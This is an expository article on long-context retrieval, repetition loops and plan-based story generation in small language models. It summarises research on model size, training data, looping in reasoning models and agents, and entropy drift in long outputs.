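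Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, hid a seven-digit code next to an identifying word, along with three decoys in the same format. The question described the item without using any of its content words, like asking about "the pet" when the text mentions only a cat. A worked example near the end of the text showed the model what to do. The table gives the share of correct answers for two Llama 3.1 models on the same background text, with 81 questions at each distance.

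| Distance back, in tokens | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| 3,000 | 60.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 44.4% | 84.0% |
| 10,000 | 28.4% | 97.5% |
| 20,000 | 17.3% | 75.3% |

This is the strongest evidence for the claim. Both models have a window of about 128,000 tokens, so both had access to the full text. The gap between them still grows from 10 percentage points at the shortest distance to 58 at the longest. Some of the gap is probably unrelated to distance. Without the worked example, the smaller model's score at 3,000 tokens dropped to 8.6% and the larger model's only to 81.5%, which suggests the smaller one had trouble with the task itself. But the example was present at every distance in the table, so it can't explain why the smaller model's score kept falling as the distance increased.

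At 128,000 tokens, the smaller model found 7 of 81 codes from a description and the larger one found none of 82. Oskin used different background texts for these two tests, so they don't show which model is better at that range. When the question contained the identifying word, the smaller model found 15 of 16 codes at that distance and the larger one found 77 of 82. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore find text 128,000 tokens away if there is a matching word. In a story, a character's name provides such a word, but a reference to "what she had promised her father" may not if the promise was made in other words.

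Much smaller models can also retrieve distant text when the task is easy enough. *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* (2026) trained models with 530 million parameters on only about 50 billion tokens. They scored close to zero at finding a fact hidden in ordinary prose. When the task was to find a single digit in random letters and numbers, the version with ordinary attention was right 72% of the time, averaged over texts of 4,000 to 96,000 tokens, where guessing would give 10%. Since this version could reach distant text, its failure on prose must have had another cause, such as difficulty picking out the relevant sentence among many plausible ones.

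In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), the smallest model did best at first. The models had trained on texts of 512 tokens, and the smallest, with 120 million parameters, could find a hidden number in texts up to 512 times as long with an accuracy above 0.8. Larger models failed at much shorter lengths because they had adapted too closely to the length of their training texts. Another 256 training steps on texts of 1,024 tokens largely fixed this, and the model with 1.1 billion parameters improved the most. A comparison of model sizes can therefore depend on a training detail that has little to do with size.

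### What the average loss hides

Olsson and colleagues found that models of all sizes gain about equally from distant text, while Oskin found a large difference between two sizes. One reason is that the average loss weights every token equally, and few tokens depend on distant text. In tests by Vakilian and colleagues, at least three quarters of the confident, correct predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

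Suppose 2% of the tokens in a story depend on distant events, and a small model has a loss of 3.0 on those tokens while a large model has a loss of 1.0. The large model assigns the right token about seven times the probability that the small model does, which could decide whether a letter in the last chapter comes from the right person. Yet this difference adds only 0.04 to the gap between their average losses. Olsson and colleagues observed small differences between models and had no reason to treat them as important.

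Results for different types of word support this explanation. Cífka and Liutkus found that most of the gain from context came from the nearest 8 to 256 tokens, and for most kinds of word GPT-J's loss levelled off after 16 to 64. The exception was proper nouns, which were the hardest words to predict with short contexts. Their loss kept falling as the context grew, and from 162 tokens on they were easier to predict than common nouns.

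Oskin's experiments on Mistral-7B show that average loss may barely reflect a model's ability to retrieve details from distant text. Attention finds earlier tokens by comparing the current token with each one's key, a stored list of numbers. When Oskin replaced the keys of distant tokens with ones that recorded only which word each token was, the loss hardly changed, but the model could no longer retrieve any of the hidden codes.

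Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* that more than a few tokens benefit. They ran three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on six books and compared predictions before and after doubling the context. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raised the probability of 53–55% of the true next tokens but lowered it for 44–45%. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 raised it for 40–45% and lowered it for 35–42%. Many of these changes are probably too small to matter. In one model, the average loss fell only from 2.105 to 2.015 as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens.

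Distant text improved the model's predictions most for nouns and adjectives, and little for function words such as prepositions. The prediction of a token also tended to improve more if the added text contained further copies of the five-token phrase that the token completed. Some of the benefit of a long context therefore comes from copying repeated phrases, which doesn't require understanding the plot.

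A direct test would measure the loss only on tokens that need distant text. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, did this with government reports of 32,000 tokens. They used a separate 8-billion-parameter model to choose the tokens, keeping those that it predicted well from the whole report and at least seven times less well from a section of 4,000 tokens. They then trained models in 109 configurations, first on short texts and afterwards on long ones, and fitted the average loss on the chosen tokens with

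$$\text{loss}=k+a\,N^{-\alpha}+b\,S^{-\beta}+c\,L^{-\gamma}$$

N is the number of parameters (31 to 821 million, excluding the vocabulary table), S is the number of short-text training tokens, and L is the number of long-text training tokens. The other symbols are constants estimated from the results. A formula fitted to the four smaller model sizes predicted the loss of the largest with an average error below 2%.

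The formula separates two of the meanings of "small", few parameters and little training. Reducing either the parameters or the training raises the loss on these tokens, even when the other stays the same. Because the formula adds the two terms, more training on long texts can make up for some of the missing parameters. Qiao and colleagues continued the largest model's long-text training to about 100 billion tokens, and its scores on retrieval tests were still rising at the end. The formula can't hold without limit, because the fitted k is negative and a loss can't be. It also doesn't show that a shortage of parameters harms predictions of these tokens more than others, since larger models predict almost every kind of token better.

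If the average loss gives these tokens too little weight, training could give them more. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) compares the predictions of a long-context model and a short-context model, and gives more weight to the tokens on which they differ most. This improved performance on long texts over equal weighting. The short-context model can be much smaller than the model being trained, so the method may add only a modest amount of computation.

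### Very small models that write stories

A model's training text can matter as much as its size. In 2023, models with around 125 million parameters seldom wrote more than a few coherent words, and it was unclear whether they were too small for English or only for the range of subjects on the web. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) tested this by training much smaller models on a dataset, also called TinyStories, of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories are two or three paragraphs long and use words that a child of three or four would know. To keep GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from repeating the same story, Eldan and Li required each story to include three words drawn at random from a list of about 1,500.

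They gave each trained model about 50 story openings, generated ten continuations of each at a temperature of 1, and had GPT-4 grade them out of 10 for grammar and consistency with the opening. The plot grades come from related models that wrote stories from instructions. Width in the table is the length of the list of numbers the network keeps for each token.

| Model | Layers | Grammar | Consistency | Plot |
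|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 2 | 4.33 | 2.41 | 3.40 |
| Width 64 | 8 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Width 256 | 2 | 7.50 | 7.20 | 6.50 |
| Width 256 | 4 | 7.64 | 7.76 | 7.18 |
| Width 256 | 12 | 7.80 | 8.38 | 7.18 |
| Width 1,024 | 1 | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.42 |
| Width 1,024 | 12 | 8.43 | 8.98 | 7.29 |
| GPT-2-small | 12 | 5.40 | 4.32 | – |
| GPT-2-large | – | 6.43 | 6.04 | – |
| GPT-4 | – | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.26 |

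The model with a width of 64 and eight layers has about a million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-2-small, but it scored slightly higher than GPT-2-small on both grammar and consistency. A model with a width of 256 and only two layers beat GPT-2-large, which is over six times the size of GPT-2-small. GPT-2 learned from web pages on many subjects. A model trained only on simple stories has far fewer words and facts to store, so it can use more of its capacity for grammar and keeping track of the characters.

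Grammar needed less capacity than consistency did. At a width of 256, going from two layers to twelve raised the grammar score by 0.30 and the consistency score by 1.18. The number of parameters alone doesn't explain the difference. A model with four layers of width 256 was more consistent and had better plots than a model with one layer of width 1,024, though its grammar was slightly worse. Its layers have about 3.1 million parameters, a quarter of the other model's 12.6 million, by the formula that Kaplan and colleagues use (roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width).

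In one of Eldan and Li's examples, Alice and Jack meet a girl who says her name is Jane and asks for theirs. A one-layer model with 21 million parameters had Jack reply "I'm Jane", while a four-layer model with 33 million had Alice introduce herself and Jack correctly. Connecting names to people takes several steps of processing, so a single layer can get them wrong even when the name is only a few words back, as it was here. An induction head, for example, needs the output of an earlier layer.

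GPT-4 graded the models' stories and had also helped write the training stories, so its scores may have favoured text that resembled its own. The openings were also for children's stories, which suited the small models better than GPT-2. But Eldan and Li cut off GPT-2's text at the first repeated run of four tokens, because after that it would repeat the same sentences over and over. This probably raised GPT-2's scores. The results are also weak evidence about long stories, since each whole story fits into a few hundred tokens.

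*Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) extended the approach to three Indian languages, training small models on simple stories, and reports good quality from models far smaller than current ones. It also cites a result in which adding high-quality synthetic text to part of TinyStories brought little or no improvement. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) provides stories in 17 languages for models with 10 to 200 million parameters. Its preliminary experiments suggest that training on synthetic stories gives more consistent characters than training on mixed web text.

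However, training on a narrow range of text can make a model's writing less varied. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which introduces a successor to TinyStories, found that some word pairs are overrepresented in TinyStories and that this probably affects which word pairs a model trained on it tends to produce.

*Once Upon a Time* (2025) varied the amount of training instead. Its small models first trained on ordinary text, then wrote stories for a larger "teacher" model, whose grades served as rewards. The model trained on the least text learned to write longer stories, but its grades stayed close to zero. The model trained on 45 times as much text received the highest grades and wrote the shortest stories after training with rewards. It scored much higher for narrative coherence and creativity than for readability, for which even this model rarely earned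 two points.

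## Looping when the next step is unknown or hard

A small model can lose track of a story because it gets too little from distant text. A model can also repeat itself when everything it needs is nearby but it can't work out what should come next. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) describes repetition and invented answers as fallbacks that a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to continue properly.

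### Running out of answers

Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 questions, each with at most 15 well-known answers, and prompted models to give 25 answers to each. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five colors. The models used greedy decoding. The researchers marked the first appearance of each answer as correct or invented, and every later appearance as a repeat.

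The Pythia models give the cleanest comparison because they all trained on the same text in the same way. The smallest mostly repeated a few answers. Larger ones repeated less and gave more correct answers, but they also made up more answers. Longer training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated itself. Later in training, it replaced many of the repeats with correct or made-up answers.

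Ivgi and colleagues also asked models about made-up subjects, for example requesting 25 manga by an artist who doesn't exist. Invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and repeats became less common. No model could know the answers, so better knowledge can't explain the difference. A large model can probably produce more titles that sound like manga, while for a small one, a title already on the list soon becomes the most probable answer. If so, a model that doesn't know the answer repeats itself only when it also lacks a plausible alternative.

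When the prompt gave no number, larger Pythia models still repeated less than smaller ones (9.7 repeats per list against 16.4) and invented more (6.2 against 2.9), so the impossible request for 25 answers is not the whole cause either.

Within a single list, the order is reversed. The 12-billion-parameter model usually gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats, and every other combination of model and questions showed the same tendency. Repeats tend to come last partly because an answer can't count as a repeat until it has appeared once, and partly because self-reinforcement helps a loop last once it has started. Neither reason explains why correct answers come before invented ones, and that order suggests that the list gets harder to continue.

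In biographies of little-known people, models gradually went from rewording facts they had already given to repeating them verbatim. Typically, 70–80% of the tokens in Wikipedia articles were distinct, but in the weaker models' output that share fell below 50% after about 150 tokens.

Random sampling reduced the repeats but produced more false answers and fewer correct ones. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, but random sampling misses it almost half the time. A factual list can therefore score better on repetition and still be less accurate. Telling instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of didn't help much, and nearly all of them invented more.

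Larger and newer models still have this problem. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that Gemma 4 31B, asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, looped in five of eight runs with reasoning on and in none with it off. With a longer limit, the model could generate thousands of tokens about one episode title, and even write "I am looping" before continuing. Suppressing the repetition doesn't give the model the missing title.

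### Loops in reasoning models

When a model gets stuck in mathematics, it is more often missing a step than a fact. Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American school competition, with 20 attempts per problem at each temperature. Several of the models were distilled, meaning they learned from reasoning written by a stronger "teacher" model. The table gives the share of attempts that looped under greedy decoding.

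| Model | Parameters | Attempts that looped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 49% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

Within each family, smaller models looped more. But the smallest OpenThinker3 model looped less than a Qwen model over twenty times its size, so training matters a lot too. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, although the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

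If a student model had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. Their argument is sound, but we can't tell from it which errors cause the looping. Most of the models looped more on hard problems, which is one clue. For the smallest OpenThinker3, the looping rate was 51% on the hardest third of problems and 13% on the easiest third. Difficulty isn't the only cause, though, because the two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

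For one counting problem, Pipis and colleagues cut the small student model's text just before its final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in all five runs and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check whether they contained any of the insights needed for a solution. Only one of the student's 50 continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's, so the student could produce a good continuation but gave it very little probability.

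Models also loop without repeating the same words. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts failed attempts at AIME math problems in which a model returned to a step it had already rejected. Under greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of failed attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 52% of those by a 7-billion-parameter model. Top-p sampling lowered these figures to 48% and 38%.

### How a learning error becomes a loop

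Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first, which they call risk aversion, needs a hard step forward and an easy step back, such as restating the problem. Suppose that the training text takes the easy step with probability p and the correct step with probability 1 − p, but the model can't tell which of n possible steps is the correct one. Its training loss is then lowest when it divides 1 − p equally among the n steps. Greedy decoding chooses the easy step whenever

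$$p>\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step has probability 0.3 and each of the five forward steps has probability 0.14. The model always goes back, even though the training text moves forward 70% of the time.

To test this, they trained a model with 85 million parameters to find its way through small graphs. In each graph, a start point leads to a hub with five paths, only one of which reaches the goal. At every point, the training examples move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. Every move is easy to learn except the choice at the hub, which depends on where each path ends. Under greedy decoding, the model moved back and forth between the start and the hub and reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. The loops disappeared when the paths were shorter, which made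 the choice easier to learn.

Raising the temperature improved accuracy but did not correct the model's probabilities. In a version whose training examples sometimes explored wrong paths, a temperature of 1 raised accuracy from near zero to 72%, but the model's routes were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

The second mechanism can cause looping even when no step is hard. In another version of the task, the training examples take each of the five paths equally often and return to the start after a wrong one. A perfect model would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly uneven, and the same path ranked first on 80% of successive visits to the hub. Greedy decoding therefore kept retrying the same paths and reached the goal in 44% of attempts, compared with about 99% with sampling.

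The second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of successive visits, although greedy decoding never chose it, which suggests that the model did not favour a path just because it had recently written it. Pipis and colleagues see a similar pattern in a small model's real attempt to count numbers divisible by 22. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. In the graph task, training examples that slightly favoured untried paths eliminated the loops under greedy decoding.

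These experiments show that either kind of error is enough to produce loops. They don't show how many loops in real models come from each kind, because nobody can list every possible next step in a proof and measure its probability.

### Statements and numbers

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some involve calculating square roots or long divisions to as many as 500 digits, and others are logic puzzles or route-planning tasks that require keeping track of many steps. The paper distinguishes number loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. The open models in the table used a temperature of 0.6 and a repetition penalty of 1.1, and Claude used its default settings.

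| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32 billion | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% |

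Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size. But statement loops become less common with size in both reasoning families here, as they do in the AIME results. Combining statement and number loops hides this decline in Qwen3, where the total stays flat only because number loops become more common.

Number loops affect models with and without reasoning training. They tend to start in calculations whose correct digits repeat. Dividing 1 by 7, for example, gives 142857 over and over, so copying the previous digits is right until the model has written as many as the user asked for. By then the recent context consists almost entirely of the pattern, and the model doesn't stop.

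Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models, and they usually start when the model can't solve a problem but keeps working on it. Just before the loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually frequent, and the model's attention concentrates on them. Duan and colleagues conclude that this concentration causes the loop. However, they only observed the concentration, and a model that is stuck for some other reason would also write "Wait" more often.

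They have better evidence that looping starts before the words repeat. They sorted a model's sentences into 200 groups by its internal representations, and found that the text began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording was still changing. A detector based on these representations gave a warning before 64–76% of statement loops, depending on the model. The warnings came about 40 sentences or more ahead on average. The detector also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal texts, which is a serious drawback if each alarm interrupts the reasoning.

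### Uncertain at first, confident later

Looping models predict the next token with high confidence, which is odd if uncertainty causes loops. In the examples that Duan and colleagues plotted, the entropy of the next-token probabilities fell towards zero as soon as the repetition began.

Most of that confidence can come from the loop itself, through the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured. Pipis and colleagues saw the same effect in reasoning models, whose probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins. They reproduced it in the graph task by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop. At the start of an attempt, the model behaved almost as it did without those examples, but once it had begun to loop, the probability of going back rose towards 1 instead of staying roughly constant. Loops can therefore be very rare in the training text and still teach a model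 to continue a loop once it has started, so the scarcity of repeated sentences in Wikipedia is weaker evidence than it seemed that models can't learn self-reinforcement from examples.

That doesn't explain why Mahaut and Franzon found high probabilities in ordinary loops from the first cycle. One possible explanation is that a model can be uncertain about the next step and still give the next word a high probability. Suppose a stuck model begins a sentence with "So" at a probability of 0.3, then restates a known fact in 19 more tokens, each at 0.95. The geometric mean over the sentence is 0.90, which looks confident even though the model was uncertain about the choice that mattered. Ivgi and colleagues likewise warn that a model's internal uncertainty may not show in its output probabilities.

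Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, describes a method that targets only the first token of a loop. The method collects a model's own loops and finds the token that starts the first repeat in each. Further training then raises the scores of alternatives that were already plausible under the model at that point, while keeping the scores of all other tokens close to their old values. In one of the company's models, "the" was the most common starting token, at 11% of loops. Words of hesitation started only a minority of loops, with "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together accounting for 13%.

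*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes the widest test of the method. The developers sampled answers to 3,061 prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and counted how many looped. The two largest models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Parameters | After instruction tuning | After first-token training | Final model |
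|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion, sparse | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion, sparse | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Before the training, the smallest model looped almost six times as often as the largest. In the final versions, which also had reinforcement learning, it looped least of all. A small model may be more likely to loop, but its size doesn't make loops unavoidable. The result also supports treating starting a loop and leaving one as separate problems, because the training changed single choices and never showed the model how to leave an established loop.

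Removing a loop doesn't necessarily lead to an answer. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* applied the same training to Qwen3.5-4B, and all 181 texts that had looped stopped looping, but 113 still ran to the length limit.

### Agents that repeat an action

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search, and reading the results. *TIDE* (2026) finds that agents often repeat actions that have already failed, and that larger models in the same family do this less. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), one agent repeated steps in 51 of 100 cooking tasks, failing 44 of them and succeeding in the other 7. The same agent had picked the right tool in all 200 tests that required only a single choice.

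*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as an agent making the same call again and getting the same result. On tasks that need many calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57% when software replaced older parts of the history with summaries. To find out why, the researchers deleted the record of the latest call from 300 histories. The agent then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

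An agent with no record of what it has done faces the same situation as before and makes the same choice, much as the graph model kept retrying the same path. In a verbatim loop, by contrast, the earlier copy makes further repetition more likely, and deleting it from the cache usually ends the loop. Missing records aren't the only reason agents repeat themselves, however, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

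Looping runs fail more often, even with strong models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so Chen and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence of how much loops reduce success. They trained agents to prefer the first new action after a loop over the repeated one. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. In Qwen3-32B, the share of looping runs fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The larger model apparently found a useful next step more often once it stopped looping.

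## Keeping a long story on course

An agent that has stopped looping still has to find a useful next step, and so does a model that is writing a story. In a story, though, nothing visibly fails when a step is useless. Here is an invented passage:

*Ilse found the letter under the stairs. The wax on it bore her father's seal. He had used that seal until the winter he left. All that winter she had watched for him from the window. The window looked out on the road, and the road was empty. She turned back to the letter and wondered what it said.*

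Each sentence follows naturally from the last. The letter leads to the seal, the seal to the father and the father to the window. But at the end Ilse has an unopened letter, as she did after the first sentence. If she is at breakfast in the next scene, holding the letter and afraid to open it, the reader will have read the same event twice.

*Narrative Planning* (2014), an older paper on automatic storytelling, treats a plot as a sound and believable sequence of character actions that turns a starting state of the story's world into a goal state. On this view, a fact stays true until some action changes it, so if Ilse burns the letter in chapter two, she can't read it in chapter nine. Her father's departure contributes to the plot only if it causes or explains something later. A scene that changes nothing in the story's world may add mood, but it doesn't advance the plot.

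### Long-range structure in generated text

In human writing, words that are far apart are still statistically connected, and the connection weakens roughly as a power of the distance between them. Several researchers have checked whether generated text has the same property.

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, trained an LSTM on the works of Shakespeare and used it to generate two million characters. The output matched Shakespeare closely in how often words and short phrases occurred. To test for longer structure, they recorded the gaps between rare words, which tend to cluster in human writing. The lengths of these gaps were still correlated a thousand gaps apart in Shakespeare, but the correlation was about zero at every distance in the LSTM's text. They had trained the network on only 128 characters of context at a time,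 so it had little chance to learn such structure.

Google's translation system produced an English version of *Les Misérables* that kept the correlations of the French. The system didn't have to create any long-range structure, because the French text already had it.

Shen (2019), in *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*, proved that mutual information falls exponentially with distance in the output of a simplified recurrent network, and measured a similar fall in LSTMs. It fell more slowly in networks with attention. In GPT-2's text it fell slowly, following a power law, for both the 117-million and the 1.5-billion-parameter versions, so this kind of long-range structure doesn't require a large model.

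It may not last for a whole story, however. In *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) had two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, write long continuations of the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Below a temperature of about 0.8, the text tended to become periodic. In one sample, something devours a man, a whale and a ship in turn, endlessly. At temperatures from 0.7 to 1.0, correlations between word meanings followed a power law at distances of up to about 2,000 words, but not beyond. The power law held over much longer distances in the human novels that Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov studied.

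These correlations measure only whether a text stays on related subjects, which it can do without having a plot. The passage about Ilse keeps returning to the letter and the father, so it would probably score well.

### Entropy that drifts

A text can also come apart gradually. If a model's probabilities were right, it would be about as uncertain while writing its own text as its loss on human text implies. The gap at position t is

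$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model text}}[-\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t})]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t})]$$

and for an accurate model it should stay near zero however long the text gets.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that a model's uncertainty about the next word grows as it generates more text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text but 61.2 on its own long outputs, and an LSTM went from 58.3 to 93.1. The paper also proved that a small average error per word, ε, puts only a loose limit on this gap in uncertainty. The limit grows roughly as √(εT) over T words, so a text a hundred times longer allows a gap ten times as large.

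This drift is the opposite of a loop, where entropy falls towards zero. It also seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that a model's own text does little lasting harm under sampling. However, the passages in their main comparison were at most 60 tokens long, and the drift builds up over hundreds of tokens.

Larger models also have this problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, mostly before post-training, on samples of up to 1,024 tokens. On Wikipedia passages and Reddit stories, entropy rose at similar rates in small and large models as the text got longer. Larger models were more stable on computer code.

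Their explanation uses a simplified model in which a text derails as soon as it includes a word that appeared only once in training. If the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of such a word at each step depends on the number of training tokens, m, as

$$m^{\,1/\alpha-1}$$

For code, where α is 1.5, ten times the data cuts the chance to 46% of its former value. For the Reddit stories, where α is 1.114, it cuts the chance only to 79%, because a larger corpus keeps adding new rare words. The drift in newer model families shrank with model size at close to these rates, but three datasets are too few to establish the link.

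People keep long outputs coherent by lowering the temperature, excluding unlikely tokens from sampling, or post-training the model. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text, which they treat as a loss of diversity. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. A current chat model is therefore more likely to write a long story that stays on topic but adds too little that is new than one that becomes incoherent.

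The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues proved that making tokens less likely if they lead to uncertain continuations could remove the drift without raising the loss. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so nobody could run it on a real model. Braverman and colleagues had proposed a version that looks one word ahead and needs less computation.

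### The same event in other words

A story can contain too little that is new even if it doesn't repeat its wording. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) includes a generated story about the silence before a storm. A woman's hands are shaking, then her fingers, then her lips, and the storm is still on its way when the text stops.

Measures based on n-grams are poor at finding this kind of repetition. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) scores redundancy by repeated three-word sequences, to catch obvious loops rather than subtler repetition. *Suri* (2024), which trained models to write about 5,000 tokens at a time, looked for longer sequences that occurred at least three times. With its main training method, 24% of outputs contained such a 5-gram and 3% contained such a 10-gram. Neither method would detect that differently worded mentions of the shaking hands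 describe the same event.

Embeddings can help detect events that a story repeats. One splits the story into scenes or blocks of equal length, computes an embedding for each, and compares every pair. Two distant blocks with very similar embeddings may describe the same event, but they may also just share a setting and characters. A run of matches is therefore stronger evidence than a single match. If blocks 3, 4 and 5 resemble blocks 13, 14 and 15 in that order, the text has probably repeated the same sequence of events.

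*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to 1,000-character blocks of text written by a group of language-model agents. Recurrences formed ordered runs more often in the agents' text than in popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of older works. However, the agents weren't writing a novel, and the researchers couldn't find machine-written books of similar length for a fairer comparison.

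*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a story's rhythm. It computed the distance between the embeddings of each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A story that dwells on one thing and then shifts abruptly scores high, and one that moves in equal steps scores low. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the human endings scored 0.105. Endings by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 0.096 before post-training, 0.089 after instruction tuning, and 22% below the human figure by the last stage of post-training. This is evidence of monotony but not necessarily of repetition, because a story that keeps returning to the same material in equal steps scores the same as one that advances in equal steps.

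To detect a repeated event directly, a checker would have to compare how each scene changes the story. This is easier if a plan states each scene's change in advance.

### Writing the plan first

Fan and colleagues' system was an early neural version of planning. They collected 303,358 stories from a Reddit forum where users post a premise and others write stories for it. The system needs no input and works in two steps:

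1. One model, trained on the premises, writes a new premise of a sentence or so.
2. A second model reads the premise and writes the story.

Both models draw each token from the ten most probable. At first the second model made little use of the premise, because nearby words were easier to learn from than the loose link between a premise and its story. Fan and colleagues froze that model and trained another on top of it, so that the new model could learn what the frozen one had missed.

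In a blind test with 400 pairs of stories and five judges per pair, people preferred the stories with a premise 67% of the time. The stories were only 150 words long, so the result is weak evidence about long plots. The stories without a premise also came from a simpler network, so the preference can't be attributed to the premise alone. Fan and colleagues still list repetition among the system's faults.

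Plan-and-Write (2019) generates a story from a title. As *COMPASS* (2022) describes it, the system first turns the title into a storyline, which is an ordered list of words, and then turns the storyline into a story. It can choose the whole list in advance or choose each word as the story proceeds. According to *MEGATRON-CNTRL* (2020), planning in advance worked better for Plan-and-Write's LSTMs.

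*MEGATRON-CNTRL* found the reverse with a newer network that also looked up relevant facts. Its repetition score was 20.0 when it planned sentence by sentence and 23.9 when it planned in advance. Without the facts, the scores were 23.6 and 24.0. Most of the advantage of planning sentence by sentence therefore came from looking up new facts for each sentence, not from the timing of the plan.

Other papers changed the form of the plan. *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation* (2019) compared keywords, summaries and compressed versions of the story as plans. *GraphPlan* (2021) learned a graph of events from existing stories, searched it for a good path and wrote a story that followed that path. Human judges found these stories more logical and coherent than stories written without a plan or from a plan that a neural network generated word by word.

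*Re3* (2022) used prompts to a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It takes a premise and proceeds as follows:

1. The model completes "The story is set in" to give a one-sentence setting.
2. It generates up to three character names and a description of each.
3. It writes a numbered outline, and the software tries again until the list is well formed.
4. For each passage, the software builds a new prompt from these parts, and the model drafts the text.
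5. Two further modules rewrite and edit the draft.

The same four researchers followed it in 2023 with DOC, which aims to improve coherence by controlling the outline in more detail. *STORYTELLER* (2025) writes each block of text from fixed plot points and also gives the model the preceding chapter to keep the style consistent.

### Why an outline helps, and what it passes on

Suppose Ilse's letter appears at the start of a 9,000-word story and explains the ending. Without an outline, the last scene depends on a sentence about 10,000 tokens back. In Oskin's retrieval test, an 8-billion-parameter model usually failed to find a described fact at that distance. If the prompt for the last scene includes the outline's line "the letter reveals that her father is alive", the fact is only a few hundred tokens away.

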